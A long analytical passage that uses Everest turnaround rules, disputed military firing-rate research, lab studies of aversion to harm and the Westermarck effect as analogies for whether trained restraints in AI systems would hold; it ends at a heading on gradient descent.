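On a very high mountain, several warnings become unreliable at once. In *Into Thin Air*, Jon Krakauer (1996) describes climbing Everest as a journalist and a paying client of the guide Rob Hall. Near the summit, short of oxygen, he felt strangely calm and had to keep reminding himself of the 7,000-foot drop on either side.

The usual signs of altitude sickness may not help either. *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (Firth, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) examined accounts of 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres. Many had been exhausted or confused, but the accounts mention nausea or vomiting in only three cases and headache in none. Firth and colleagues suspect that headache and nausea are poor predictors of fatal brain swelling at that height. Another possible explanation is that people with headaches turned back early and survived, in which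 case the signal was working.

Experience can also lead a guide to believe the mountain is safer than it is. Hall had put 39 climbers on the summit between 1990 and 1995. The mountaineer David Breashears told Krakauer that Hall had enjoyed brilliant weather on summit days, season after season, and had never been caught in a storm high on the mountain. This resembles extinction, in that each safe return weakens the expectation of harm, although Hall may simply have drawn a reasonable conclusion from too few bad days.

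So climbers decide in advance when to turn back. The latest sensible time is roughly

$$t_{\text{turn}} = t_{\text{dark}} - d - m$$

where $t_{\text{dark}}$ is nightfall, $d$ is the time needed to get down to camp, and $m$ is a margin for trouble. On 10 May 1996, Krakauer took nearly five hours to get down from the summit, including a long wait in a queue. If darkness falls at about seven in the evening, turning at one o'clock leaves an hour's margin and turning at two leaves none. Bottled oxygen set an even earlier deadline, since Krakauer expected everyone's supply to run out by four or five.

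The rule also had a psychological purpose. Roberto (2005), in *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies*, writes that Hall and Scott Fischer, an American guide leading a second team, knew how hard people find it to give up close to the top. They expected the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue because one has already invested so much. Hall repeatedly lectured his clients about keeping to the turnaround time. He told them that "any bloody idiot" with enough determination could get up the hill, and that the hard part was getting down alive.

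### Everest, 10 May 1996

Hall's team left their highest camp shortly before midnight, and Fischer's soon followed. Nobody had fixed ropes on the upper ridge in advance, so queues formed below the difficult sections. By 11:30 a.m., three of Hall's clients, Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke, judged they were unlikely to reach the top by one o'clock, so they went down. Hutchison was back in camp by two.

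Krakauer reached the summit a little after one, and Hall at 2:10. Hall then waited more than an hour for a client named Doug Hansen, who arrived some time after three. Fischer reached the top at around 3:30. (Krakauer's later book, in the summary by the study guide SuperSummary, puts Fischer there at 3:40 and has Hansen still approaching at four.)

Hansen collapsed soon after starting down. Hall stayed with him on the ridge, and both died. By then a storm had reached the upper mountain. It killed eight climbers that night (Schaffer, 2026, *'I wish I'd never gone'*). Five of them, including both leaders, were from the two guided teams.

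Hall had turned Hansen back 330 feet below the summit the year before, then persuaded him to return at a reduced price. Krakauer suggests that this made it especially hard to turn him back a second time, particularly while Fischer's clients were still going up. Hall also had business reasons to continue, because none of his clients had reached the top in 1995.

Roberto's account shows how team organisation weakened the rule. Hall had announced early in the expedition that his word would be "absolute law, beyond appeal", because he expected clients to argue when he told them to turn round. He had not prepared for his own temptation to continue, and when he fell behind schedule, nobody challenged him. On Fischer's team, the guide Neal Beidleman was worried about the time but kept quiet because he ranked third among the guides.

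The turnaround time was vague. Krakauer's article says it would "probably" be one o'clock, whereas Fischer spoke of a two o'clock rule. LitCharts' guide to Krakauer's book *Into Thin Air* says Hall had suggested both times and never settled on either. A leader who has not committed to a time can keep climbing past one o'clock without feeling that he has broken his word.

### What the death records add

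We can't tell from one terrible day whether late climbers die more often in general. Firth and colleagues found that the median summit time on the standard routes was between nine and ten in the morning for climbers who survived, and between one and two in the afternoon for those who died. Of the 94 deaths they studied above 8,000 metres, 53 happened while descending from the summit.

Reaching the summit late may cause deaths by leaving climbers less daylight and oxygen, but climbers who are already ill or exhausted also arrive late. Firth and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat a late summit as an early sign of fatigue, though they caution that their data show only an association. A turnaround time could be useful in either case. If lateness is a sign of exhaustion, a climber too confused to recognise their own condition can still check the time.

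It is a crude proxy, though. The median summit time among those who died was before two o'clock, so a two o'clock rule would still have let about half of them reach the top. At least a quarter had arrived by noon. Turning back does not guarantee safety either, since 16 of the 94 climbers who died had already turned back.

Descending from the summit has since become much safer. Dodge, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Updates to mortality on Mount Everest* that 3.0% of climbers who reached the top by the standard spring routes between 1982 and 2006 died on the way down, compared with 0.8% between 2007 and 2024. They suggest many possible reasons, such as fixed ropes all the way to the summit, better forecasts and oxygen equipment, and more support from Sherpas. They did not compare summit times, so their figures can't show whether climbers now keep to turnaround rules more strictly. Extreme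 exhaustion remains common among those who die.

*Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) studied people making their first attempt on the mountain. Those who had climbed in Nepal before were more likely to reach the top, but no less likely to die. Experience may bring both skill and boldness, whose effects on the risk of death cancel out, or climbers who know more may attempt more. The data can't separate these explanations.

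### Keeping a rule near the summit

Göran Kropp, a Swedish climber, had turned back on Everest a week before the disaster. He was alone, without bottled oxygen, and no more than an hour from the top. It was two o'clock, and he thought he would be too tired to get down if he went on, a judgement that Hall praised.

Being close to the summit does not always defeat restraint, then. Kropp had no client to please, and his reason for stopping was the danger itself. Hutchison and his companions had a definite time in mind and could see from their pace, well before the deadline, that they would probably miss it. They gave up a poor chance of success, while Hansen would have had to give up a summit almost within reach. (Money alone did not decide it, since the clients who turned back had spent as much as $70,000 each.)

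Hall wanted to live, understood the danger and had made the rule himself. But he had competing goals, and only he had the authority to enforce the rule. He doesn't seem to have reasoned his way around it especially skilfully. Legal limits on a driver's hours are at least set by someone who doesn't want to make the journey. An expedition leader could publicly announce a single turnaround time, let someone who gains nothing from reaching the summit decide when to turn back, and tell clients to speak up if the leader ignores the time. These suggestions follow from what went wrong in 1996, though nobody has tested them experimentally.

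Turnaround rules are a clear example of people trying to keep a limit after the feelings behind it have become unreliable. They are weak evidence about AI because climbers already want to live. The failure on Everest is more informative because it shows that wanting to survive and planning for temptation may not be enough when the tempted person can waive the rule.

### Judging the decision by the outcome

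Hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was, affects most accounts of the disaster. Krakauer insists that nothing he saw early that afternoon suggested a deadly storm. The clouds below looked like the harmless ones that rose from the valley almost every day. He calls the storm fairly typical for Everest and thinks that if it had come two hours later, probably nobody would have died. Even then, Hall's decision to wait for Hansen would have been just as risky, but few people would have heard of it.

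Lateness does not fully explain who died. All six of Fischer's clients who tried for the summit reached it and survived, although some arrived well after two o'clock. Andy Harris, one of Hall's guides, died even though he reached the top only minutes after Krakauer. The eyewitness evidence is also uncertain. Krakauer wrote in his article that he watched Harris walk to the edge of camp, but he later learned that he had mistaken another climber for Harris while short of oxygen.

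Queues certainly delayed both teams, and they are another popular explanation. But Huey and colleagues found that in 2019, 1.0% of climbers died on the two most crowded summit days and 1.2% on the others. Crowds may gather on days with good weather, which could hide any harm from crowding.

To measure how dangerous it is to break a turnaround rule, researchers would need to know how often climbers break one and return safely. Such climbs rarely become cautionary tales. In 1963 Tom Hornbein and Willi Unsoeld reached the summit of Everest at sunset and spent the night in the open above 28,000 feet, and Unsoeld lost his toes. Krakauer, whose father was a friend of Unsoeld, calls the climb one of the great feats of mountaineering.

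## Reluctance to harm: military training and the evidence about it

Most people are reluctant to hurt others. Fear, hunger and fatigue protect the person who feels them, but this reluctance protects someone else. It is therefore closer to what developers want from AI systems, whose trained restraints are mainly meant to protect people.

A climber who has lost her fear but still wants to live has a reason to be careful. Someone who no longer minds hurting a stranger may have no other reason to hold back, and may gain by going ahead. In battle, reluctance to harm can even get a soldier killed, because the enemy he spares may shoot him. If soldiers stayed reluctant despite training and orders, that would be strong evidence against the argument about planners, whereas success in training the reluctance away would be strong evidence for the argument. According to a famous story about American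 infantrymen, the army succeeded.

### Marshall's figures and Grossman's theory

S. L. A. Marshall was a newspaperman who became a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he wrote that no more than a quarter of infantrymen, and on average only 15%, used their weapons against the enemy in an engagement. He blamed fear, a general tendency to let a few people do the work, and an upbringing that teaches the normal man to fear aggression. He proposed changes in training and later reported that 55% of men fired in Korea. According to HistoryNet, he found that it was not unusual for close to 100% to fire in Vietnam.

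In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a retired US Army officer and psychologist, uses these figures to argue that nearly everyone has an innate resistance to killing other people, and that armies learned to overcome it after 1945. A passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Killology Research Group* describes the army replacing bull's-eye targets with man-shaped ones that pop up and fall when hit, so that shooting at a human figure becomes a conditioned response. EJMAS's review of *On Killing* quotes him naming two other methods, desensitization (recruits chant "Kill, kill") and denial. The publisher's summary, Hachette Speakers Bureau's *On Killing*, gives firing rates of 15 to 20% for the Second World War, about 50% for Korea and more than 90% for Vietnam.

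The firing rates for all three wars trace back to Marshall. If they are accurate, military training is an excellent case for the argument about planners, because an institution identified a limit, worked out what triggers it and trained people past it, with more success in each war.

### The missing data

In 1988 Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, published the results of his search for Marshall's evidence. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot* describes what he found. Marshall said he had based the figures on group interviews with rifle companies just after combat, but he variously gave the number of companies as about 400, 603 and "something over 500". He also said each interview took two to four days. At that rate, even 400 would have kept him busy until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. The assistant who attended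 most of the interviews could not remember Marshall asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain none of the necessary calculations. Spiller concluded that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention".

A man who had been Marshall's personal assistant in Europe defended him in a letter in American Heritage, *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He thought Marshall had done perhaps a hundred interviews. He wrote that Marshall had of course not asked who fired, because the answers would have been about as accurate as schoolchildren's answers about brushing their teeth. But the two men had discussed the matter, and the assistant shared Marshall's belief that many American soldiers were not aggressive. He still thought Marshall was wrong to put a number on it.

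For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several group interviews with soldiers in Korea in 1953. Marshall sat in a bunker with about half a dozen men, asked them what they had seen and done, and took a few cryptic notes. Brennan found this an effective way to reconstruct a fight, but the question of who had fired came up only incidentally. Chambers thinks Marshall's famous figure for the share of soldiers who fired was probably a guess.

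In the first battle Marshall studied, at Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, the problem was too much shooting. One man ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees, and the Americans fired wildly at trees and bushes. He then admitted he had seen no enemy, but the men ignored orders to cease fire. This account comes from the army's history of the battle, which two colleagues edited from Marshall's manuscript.

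### Other evidence on who fired

Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, tested Marshall's claim against Canadian records. The Canadians fought the same enemy in the same places as the Americans, with similar equipment. In questionnaires filled in after combat, Canadian officers who commented on the amount of rifle fire typically complained that there was too much. British and Canadian weapons specialists also questioned officers and private soldiers from more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe between June 1944 and May 1945. They do not seem to have noticed any sign that most riflemen weren't taking part. A report's failure to mention a problem is weak evidence, but these specialists were studying how soldiers used their weapons and could hardly have missed a problem on that scale.

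Engen mentions some complaints about men not firing that are independent of Marshall, nearly all from US Army reports. But soldiers can hold their fire for many reasons, such as terror, exhaustion, lack of a target, or orders to wait. A low firing rate may also be a sign of discipline. Canadian training discouraged early fire because it gave away the position, and an American wartime survey found that inexperienced replacements often fired before they could see a target.

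Even an accurate rate would not show that most men were unable to kill. Marshall could seldom have interviewed a company about more than one action, so he could not know whether the same men held back each time. Suppose every rifleman had a 20% chance of firing in any one action, independently of the others. The share who had fired at least once after $n$ actions would be

$$1 - 0.8^{\,n}$$

which is 89% after ten actions. The same rate would also result if one man in five always fired and the other four never did. Only the second pattern would suggest a lasting resistance in most people.

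In 2009, Grossman replied to Engen's criticism, arguing that later research and experience had confirmed Marshall's main conclusion, whatever the faults of his method, and that armies and police forces had relied on it for half a century. The army's adoption of Marshall's ideas shows that it believed him, but doesn't establish that he was right. Defenders also point to low killing rates in the American Civil War and among Argentine conscripts in the Falklands. Those low rates may be real, but fear, poor training and bad visibility could also explain them.

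The rise after 1945 also has other possible explanations. Chambers cites the historian Kelly Jordan, who accepts the Korean figure but attributes it to smaller squads and more automatic weapons. Firing is also not the same as trying to kill. An account from the Australian Army Research Centre describes Australians in Vietnam who pointed their weapons roughly towards the enemy and fired repeatedly without a specific target. One explanation for their poor shooting was that some men deliberately aimed off target, a habit that training with blanks had encouraged, so even a deliberate miss may not have been an attempt to spare anyone.

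The firing rates of 15 to 25% for the Second World War, 55% for Korea and 90% or more for Vietnam are not reliable measurements, and neither is the sixfold increase calculated from them. Some soldiers in some battles did not fire, and reluctance to kill was probably one of the reasons. Training with realistic targets may well make soldiers quicker to shoot. No one knows how many soldiers this reluctance stopped from firing, or how much training reduced it.

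### Pretend murder in a laboratory

Better evidence that the reluctance exists comes from an experiment in which nobody could get hurt. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested whether people dislike harmful acts only because they care about the victim, or also because the act itself disturbs them. They divided 108 adults into three groups.

The first group performed five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun into the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. Before each act, the experimenter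 described it and stressed that it was pretend and harmless. Participants then thought about it for a minute, while those who were going to act held the hammer or gun.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance (TPR), which rises when small blood vessels tighten, as they tend to in unpleasant stress. The formula is

$$\text{TPR} = 80 \times \frac{\text{mean arterial pressure}}{\text{cardiac output}}$$

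with pressure in mmHg and output in litres of blood a minute. Ordinary resting values of 90 and 5 give a TPR of 1,440. The table shows the average change from each person's own resting level.

| Group | While thinking about the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless acts | +29 | −28 |

The group that performed the attacks reacted more strongly than those who watched (p < 0.05) and those who performed harmless acts (p < 0.01). This difference was already present before the first attack. If the stress came only from concern for the victim, watching the attacks should have been as stressful as performing them. The two groups reported similar increases in negative feeling in questionnaires, but their blood vessels reacted differently.

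The effects are modest, since a rise of 75 is only about 5% of a typical resting value. Individuals varied a great deal, and the team lost physiological data from 33 people because of equipment faults and other problems. Embarrassment, or worry about accidentally hurting the assistant, could also have added to the stress of those who carried out the attacks. Cushman and colleagues present Grossman's claim that soldiers often miss on purpose as established fact, but their results do not depend on it.

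Later work supports the distinction. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how much it would bother them to see someone suffer, for instance by falling down stairs, or to do something unpleasant but harmless, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In four experiments, discomfort with the act predicted how strongly people condemned harm in moral dilemmas better than discomfort with suffering did. In a fifth, the unpleasantness of the act and the expected suffering each made a large independent contribution. These studies used questionnaires, so they do not replicate the bodily measurements.

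The aversion seems to respond to the form of an act and to persist even when people know the act is harmless. That makes it look like a heuristic limit that uses resemblance to violence as a proxy for harm. It can therefore produce false alarms, as it does with a rubber knife. Cushman and colleagues suggest that it may also fail to respond to harmful acts that don't resemble violence, such as signing a torture order or pressing a button that releases a bomb. They did not test this, but it would fit Soares's remark about people who would refuse to stab a lineup of civilians but might still drop the bomb. Concern for the victim is closer to goal content, and it could also stop someone from pressing the button, provided that she thinks about the people below.

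### How much is evolved

Grossman treats the resistance to killing as innate and compares people with animals that settle fights by display. But some animals do kill their own kind. Between 1974 and 1977, Jane Goodall's team in Tanzania recorded one band of chimpanzees wiping out another. Natural selection can favour restraint where a fight would injure the winner too, or where the victim is a relative, but it does not favour restraint for the good of the species. There is therefore no reason to expect it to produce a general block on killing strangers.

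Cushman and colleagues describe a more plausible mixture of evolution and learning, which the psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995. Children find another person's distress unpleasant. When they hit or push someone, the victim cries, and after enough repetitions the act becomes unpleasant too, much as a tone that comes before a shock becomes frightening. On this account, the response to distress may be largely evolved, while children learn from experience which acts to associate with it. Blair argued that psychopaths lack the aversion.

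The handgun result also suggests that learning plays a part, since guns are too recent for natural selection to have produced a specific aversion to firing one. The team measured reactions to the acts involving the hammer, the gun and the doll, and found no significant change from earlier to later acts. People must have learned what a gun does, at least from films and warnings. But an experiment on adults cannot separate what they inherited from what they learned, and nobody can say how much each contributes.

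### Distance, orders and shared responsibility

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the best-documented study of how circumstances weaken this reluctance. Milgram told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a participant objected, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to go on.

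With the victim in another room, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. When the victim sat in the same room, 40% did so, and when participants had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate, 30% did. Authority also mattered. Only about a fifth continued to the end when the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone. When a second person pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the test, 37 of 40 took part to the end. But when two other supposed participants refused to go on, 36 of 40 also stopped before the maximum.

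Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and protested as they continued, so they felt the reluctance and overrode it. Distance weakens this reluctance, but Milgram's results do not show which part of it, because a victim in another room is harder to see, hear and touch. Some participants also doubted that the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues later found in his archive that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the headline figure probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly harm someone in this way.

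Milgram, not the participants, arranged the room, the orders and the division of labour that got around their reluctance. This makes the experiment a case of exploitation, like soft food that people swallow before they feel full. Military training is harder to classify, because the army designs it but a recruit may want it to work. Neither case shows a person setting out alone to defeat a limit that protects others.

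### What law keeps in force

States have tried to suspend soldiers' reluctance to kill in some cases and preserve it in others. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters, but forbid them to kill prisoners, the wounded or those who have surrendered, or to target civilians. These rules depend on who the victim is, not on what the act looks like, so they apply equally to killing with a bayonet, a bomb or a signed order. Many military codes also require soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and since the Nuremberg trials, obedience has generally been no excuse for a war crime. That rule addresses the weakness Milgram exposed by holding people responsible for what they do under orders.

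Rules against killing civilians can be weakly enforced. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, many at close range. A court-martial rejected Lieutenant William Calley's defence that he had followed orders, but he was the only man convicted for the killings, and he spent only about three years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

Some soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, although their officers ordered them to and the men around them were firing. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and arranged for the villagers to be flown out. He told his crew to open fire on the American soldiers if they shot at the villagers. He gave this order as part of a plan to keep the villagers alive, and an aversion to violent acts would hardly have led him to give it.

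## Sexual aversion between people raised together

Adult brothers and sisters who grew up together rarely want to have sex with each other. In 1891, the Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that any two people who live closely together from early childhood develop an "innate aversion" to sex with each other, and that knowing they are related has little to do with it. Researchers call this the Westermarck effect.

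Sexual aversion between people raised together, if it exists, is the strongest candidate for an evolved limit that held despite people's deliberate plans. For generations, families in Taiwan raised unrelated children together to marry them to each other. Officials recorded what happened to thousands of these couples, so the evidence is much better than Marshall's guesses about who fired in battle.

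### The danger and the cue

The danger is inbreeding. Most people carry some rare gene variants that do harm only in someone who inherits a copy from both parents, and close relatives often carry the same ones. Let $q$ be the frequency of such a variant in the population, and let $F$ be the chance that a child's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in a recent ancestor. The child then inherits two harmful copies with probability

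$$F\,q + (1 - F)\,q^2$$

$F$ is close to 0 if the parents are unrelated, 1/16 if they are first cousins and 1/4 if they are siblings. For a variant with a frequency of 1%, the risk is 1 in 10,000 for unrelated parents and about 1 in 390 for siblings.

*Extreme inbreeding in a European ancestry sample from the contemporary UK population* (Yengo, Wray and Visscher, 2019) identified 125 people, among about 456,000 British volunteers, whose DNA suggested that their parents were very close relatives, such as siblings or an uncle and niece. On seven traits, including height and cognitive ability, these people averaged 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations below the other volunteers. Milder inbreeding also seems to matter. *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes*, a study of 1.4 million people, found that those as inbred as a typical child of first cousins had 55% lower odds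 of having children.

People cannot see genetic relatedness, so an aversion that prevents inbreeding has to respond to a proxy. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) surveyed more than 600 people and found evidence for two proxies. One is seeing one's mother care for a new baby, which is available to an older child. The other is the number of years the two children live together, which a younger child can use despite not having been born when the mother cared for the older one as a baby.

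Younger siblings who had lived longer with an older brother or sister of the opposite sex felt more disgust at the thought of sex with that sibling and were more willing to help them. Older siblings who had seen their mother with the younger one as a baby felt strong aversion however long they had shared a home. Years of living together predicted aversion even when people believed that the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, so aversion seems to depend more on living together than on what people know about whether they are related.

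These are correlations, and results from other surveys are less consistent. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, asked Chinese students about a fictional brother and sister who became lovers. Among students with one opposite-sex sibling, a small age gap predicted stronger disapproval only in men, most of whom had an older sister. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found no such effect of years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling.

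### Taiwan's adopted brides

Studies of siblings can't easily separate the effect of growing up together from the effect of the taboo, because siblings nearly always experience both. In Taiwan, custom required some people who had grown up together to marry.

In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf describes two ways families there could find a wife for a son, which he calls major and minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple were adults and usually first met on their wedding day. In a minor marriage, the son's parents adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her to be his wife. A woman who had a son and then a daughter would commonly give the daughter away and nurse her future daughter-in-law instead.

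Minor marriage saved the groom's family money, since an adult bride and her wedding cost far more than a baby, and a girl raised in the house was expected to get on better with her mother-in-law. It also let her birth parents give up a daughter they considered a burden. According to Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion*, 3,046 women in northern Taiwan had 6,201 daughters and gave up most of them before the girls were a year old. When Wolf began his fieldwork there in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had had minor marriages.

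Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945. In 1905 its police interviewed every adult on the island, and afterwards local heads had to report each birth, marriage and divorce within ten days. Wolf used these registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. Women who had entered their husband's family at an early age had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbours about the love lives of 551 women. By their accounts, which are gossip and therefore weak evidence, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs.

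The age at which the girl arrived made a large difference. Wolf measured fertility as births $B$ divided by years of marriage $Y$ between the ages of 15 and 45. He also calculated an index that subtracts five births for each of the $D$ divorces:

$$\text{fertility} = \frac{B}{Y} \qquad \text{index} = \frac{B - 5D}{Y}$$

The difference between the two, divided by five, gives the divorce rate. The table applies this to Wolf's figures for minor marriages.

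| Wife's age at adoption | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Divorces per 1,000 years of marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 13 |
| 2 | 210 | 10 |
| 4 | 238 | 12 |
| 6 | 235 | 8 |
| 8 | 242 | 4 |
| 10 | 265 | 9 |
| 12 | 274 | 5 |

Girls who arrived before their first birthday later had about a third fewer births than girls who arrived at twelve. The divorce figures are more erratic because the stigma was so strong that few couples divorced.

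Some parents adopted a girl before they had a son, so the husband was the baby when the couple met. These couples had 193 births per 1,000 years of marriage, nearly as few as the 180 among couples in which the wife had been the baby. Wolf concludes that both sexes develop the aversion and that its strength depends mainly on how old the younger of the two was when they met.

Nobody knows what produces the aversion. Wolf suspects that a small child's attachment to an older one, and the care the older child gives in return, prevent sexual desire between them later. One colleague suggested that children nursed by the same woman come to smell like relatives. Another pointed out that girls and boys start playing separately at about age three, so a girl who arrives after that would spend less time with her future husband.

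### Resentment, status and taboo

Critics have offered explanations that need no evolved aversion. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, mention that adoption may have traumatised the girls, or that they may have resented a boy whose parents treated him better. Minor marriages also had low status. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, adds Read's argument that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the wedding that they were not. If so, the marriage required them to break an incest taboo they had followed all their lives.

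Low status cannot easily explain why age at adoption mattered, since a girl who arrived at ten had the same kind of marriage as one who arrived at birth. Resentment and taboo are harder to dismiss, because a girl adopted as a baby endured any bad treatment for longer and spent more years thinking of the boy as her brother. Wolf considered and rejected several such alternatives, but births and divorces are only indirect measures of desire, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

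Justine McCabe's study of a Lebanese village avoids the problem of adoption, because the brides had not been taken from their parents as babies. She compared marriages between the children of two brothers, who often grow up in close contact, with all other marriages in the village. Shor and Simchai report that the cousin marriages had 23% fewer children and four times the divorce rate, though the study covered only one village.

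Shor and Simchai also object to the word "aversion". Couples in Taiwan's minor marriages still had more than four children on average, which suggests that growing up together reduced their desire without eliminating it.

### Marriages in the kibbutzim

Israel's kibbutzim, or collective farming communities, once raised children of about the same age together in groups. The children ate, bathed and slept in a communal house from birth and spent only two to four hours a day with their parents. In the early 1970s the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way in 211 kibbutzim. He had calculated that about 4% of the marriages, or roughly 110, should be between members of the same group, but only 14 were. None of those 14 couples had been raised together throughout their first six years. Shepher also studied all 65 adolescents and adults of the second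 generation in one kibbutz. According to the abstract on PsychTable, he found no sexual activity between people born there who belonged to the same group.

Shepher concluded that children who live together until the age of six lose sexual interest in each other. But few people anywhere marry a classmate, and most of these young adults met other partners during their army service. Shor cites a reanalysis by Hartung, who found about as many marriages within groups as chance would predict, given the other partners available. The age limit of six is also uncertain. Luo points out that 12 of the 14 couples had been in the same group only after the age of three, so the same data would fit a limit of three.

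Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had lived in the communal system until at least the age of six. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one member of their group, another 20% remembered moderate attraction, and 43% had been indifferent. Two women reported aversion. Only three people had had full consensual intercourse with someone from their group.

Half of the interviewees said they had not wanted to damage the group. Many of the women had found boys their own age immature. Shepher had claimed that parents favoured marriages within the group, but his evidence was one parent's joke. Several earlier researchers had described strict rules against sex between classmates. One woman had been attracted to a classmate since they were 18. They got together only years later in New York, kept the relationship secret, and separated when they went back to Israel.

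The interviews have their own weaknesses. Shor and Simchai found participants largely through personal acquaintance and relied on memories that were sometimes fifty years old. They also counted participants as attracted if they had desired even one classmate. People from loosely knit groups had about 80 to 110 times the odds of reporting attraction, but 60 interviews are too few to support an estimate that large or that precise.

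Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel then surveyed 49 people who had grown up in kibbutzim and published the results in 2012 as support for Westermarck. Shor describes the results as mixed. Men who had lived with a female classmate for longer found the idea of sex with her less appealing, but among women the effect was reversed. On a scale from −10 to 10, the men's average attraction to their classmates was about −2 in one sample and −1.4 in the other. Answers varied widely, and an average like that is compatible with a strong attraction to one person.

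Other defenders of Westermarck argued that many of Shor and Simchai's interviewees had grown up when children were already spending more time at home. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai replied that they had excluded anyone who hadn't spent six full years in the communal house. Older interviewees did report less attraction, but they had also grown up before the sexual revolution, under much stricter rules.

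Lieberman and Lobel's participants judged sex between siblings far more wrong than sex between classmates, although they had spent more time with their classmates. Shor attributes the difference to the incest taboo. It also fits Lieberman's earlier finding that seeing one's mother with a baby is a stronger cue of kinship than living together, since children could have seen this during their afternoons at home. The kibbutz evidence therefore counts against the claim that living together is enough to produce revulsion. But it is compatible with a weaker effect, and Shor and Simchai themselves think that growing up together probably reduces attraction, perhaps through simple habituation.

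### From aversion to rule

Westermarck also hypothesized that the aversion gave rise to the incest taboo. In his view, people who feel disgust at the thought of sex with their own siblings condemn it in others and eventually outlaw it. Sigmund Freud thought instead that a child's first desires are incestuous and that society needs the taboo to suppress them. Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, took the unhappy marriages in Taiwan as evidence that people are not inclined to do what the taboo forbids.

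Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found some evidence that sexual aversion to a sibling leads to moral judgement of incest. Among people who had not seen their mother care for their sibling as a baby, those who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling judged incest between other people more harshly. Years lived with a same-sex sibling made no difference. These comparisons involved only 47 and 30 people, and they cannot show how the taboo began. It may also have arisen because families wanted to avoid sexual rivalry at home, or to gain allies by marrying their children to outsiders.

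Whatever its origin, the rule against incest covers cases that the aversion doesn't. Siblings separated at birth by adoption have no shared childhood to create an aversion, but Britain's Sexual Offences Act 2003 forbids sex between close relatives whether or not they grew up together. The Act also covers some step-relatives when one of them is under 18, where the danger is abuse rather than inbreeding.

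The aversion also fails in some families where the cues are present. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues surveyed 1,863 adults with at least one opposite-sex sibling for *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (2024). Thirteen per cent reported some sexual contact with a sibling, mostly beginning in childhood, and about half of the incidents met the researchers' definition of coercion. The rate was higher among half-siblings and step-siblings. The participants volunteered online, so the true rate could be quite different. Children of incest are much rarer, at about 1 in 3,650 people in the British sample. Yengo and colleagues consider that figure an underestimate because healthier people were more likely to volunteer.

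Marriage rules don't always follow genetic risk. Chinese custom opposed marriage between people with the same surname, even if only very distantly related, but let parents marry their son to a girl his mother had nursed. Many societies encourage marriage between cousins.

### Why this limit lasted

People have little to gain by defeating this aversion. Nearly everyone can find a partner outside the family, whereas a hungry person cannot do without food, and a soldier may die if he hesitates. There is also no known equivalent of a cup of coffee or a few deep breaths that would silence it for an evening. And most people are glad to have it. Contraception removes most of the genetic danger, so someone who cared only about inbreeding could drop the limit, but hardly anyone wants to. (They may have other reasons, such as keeping the peace in the family.)

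Taiwanese parents are the exception, because they had a good deal to gain from these marriages. They got the couples to marry and have children, but do not seem to have changed how the couples felt. That conclusion depends on Westermarck's explanation of the low fertility. The couples were unrelated, so the aversion arose without any risk of inbreeding, much as people recoil from a pretend attack with a rubber knife.

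This makes minor marriage an awkward case for the argument about planners. The limit survived as a feeling even though powerful people would have been better off without it. But the marriages were planned by the parents, not by the children who felt the reluctance, and overriding that reluctance carried no risk of inbreeding.

Nobody made a skilled attempt to prevent the aversion, either. A textbook from Pearson reports that Wolf's informants blamed the couples' lack of interest on familiarity, so at least some people had noticed the cause. According to Wolf's figures, parents could have avoided much of the trouble by adopting a ten-year-old girl, but most still preferred a baby.

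## How natural selection and gradient descent install a limit

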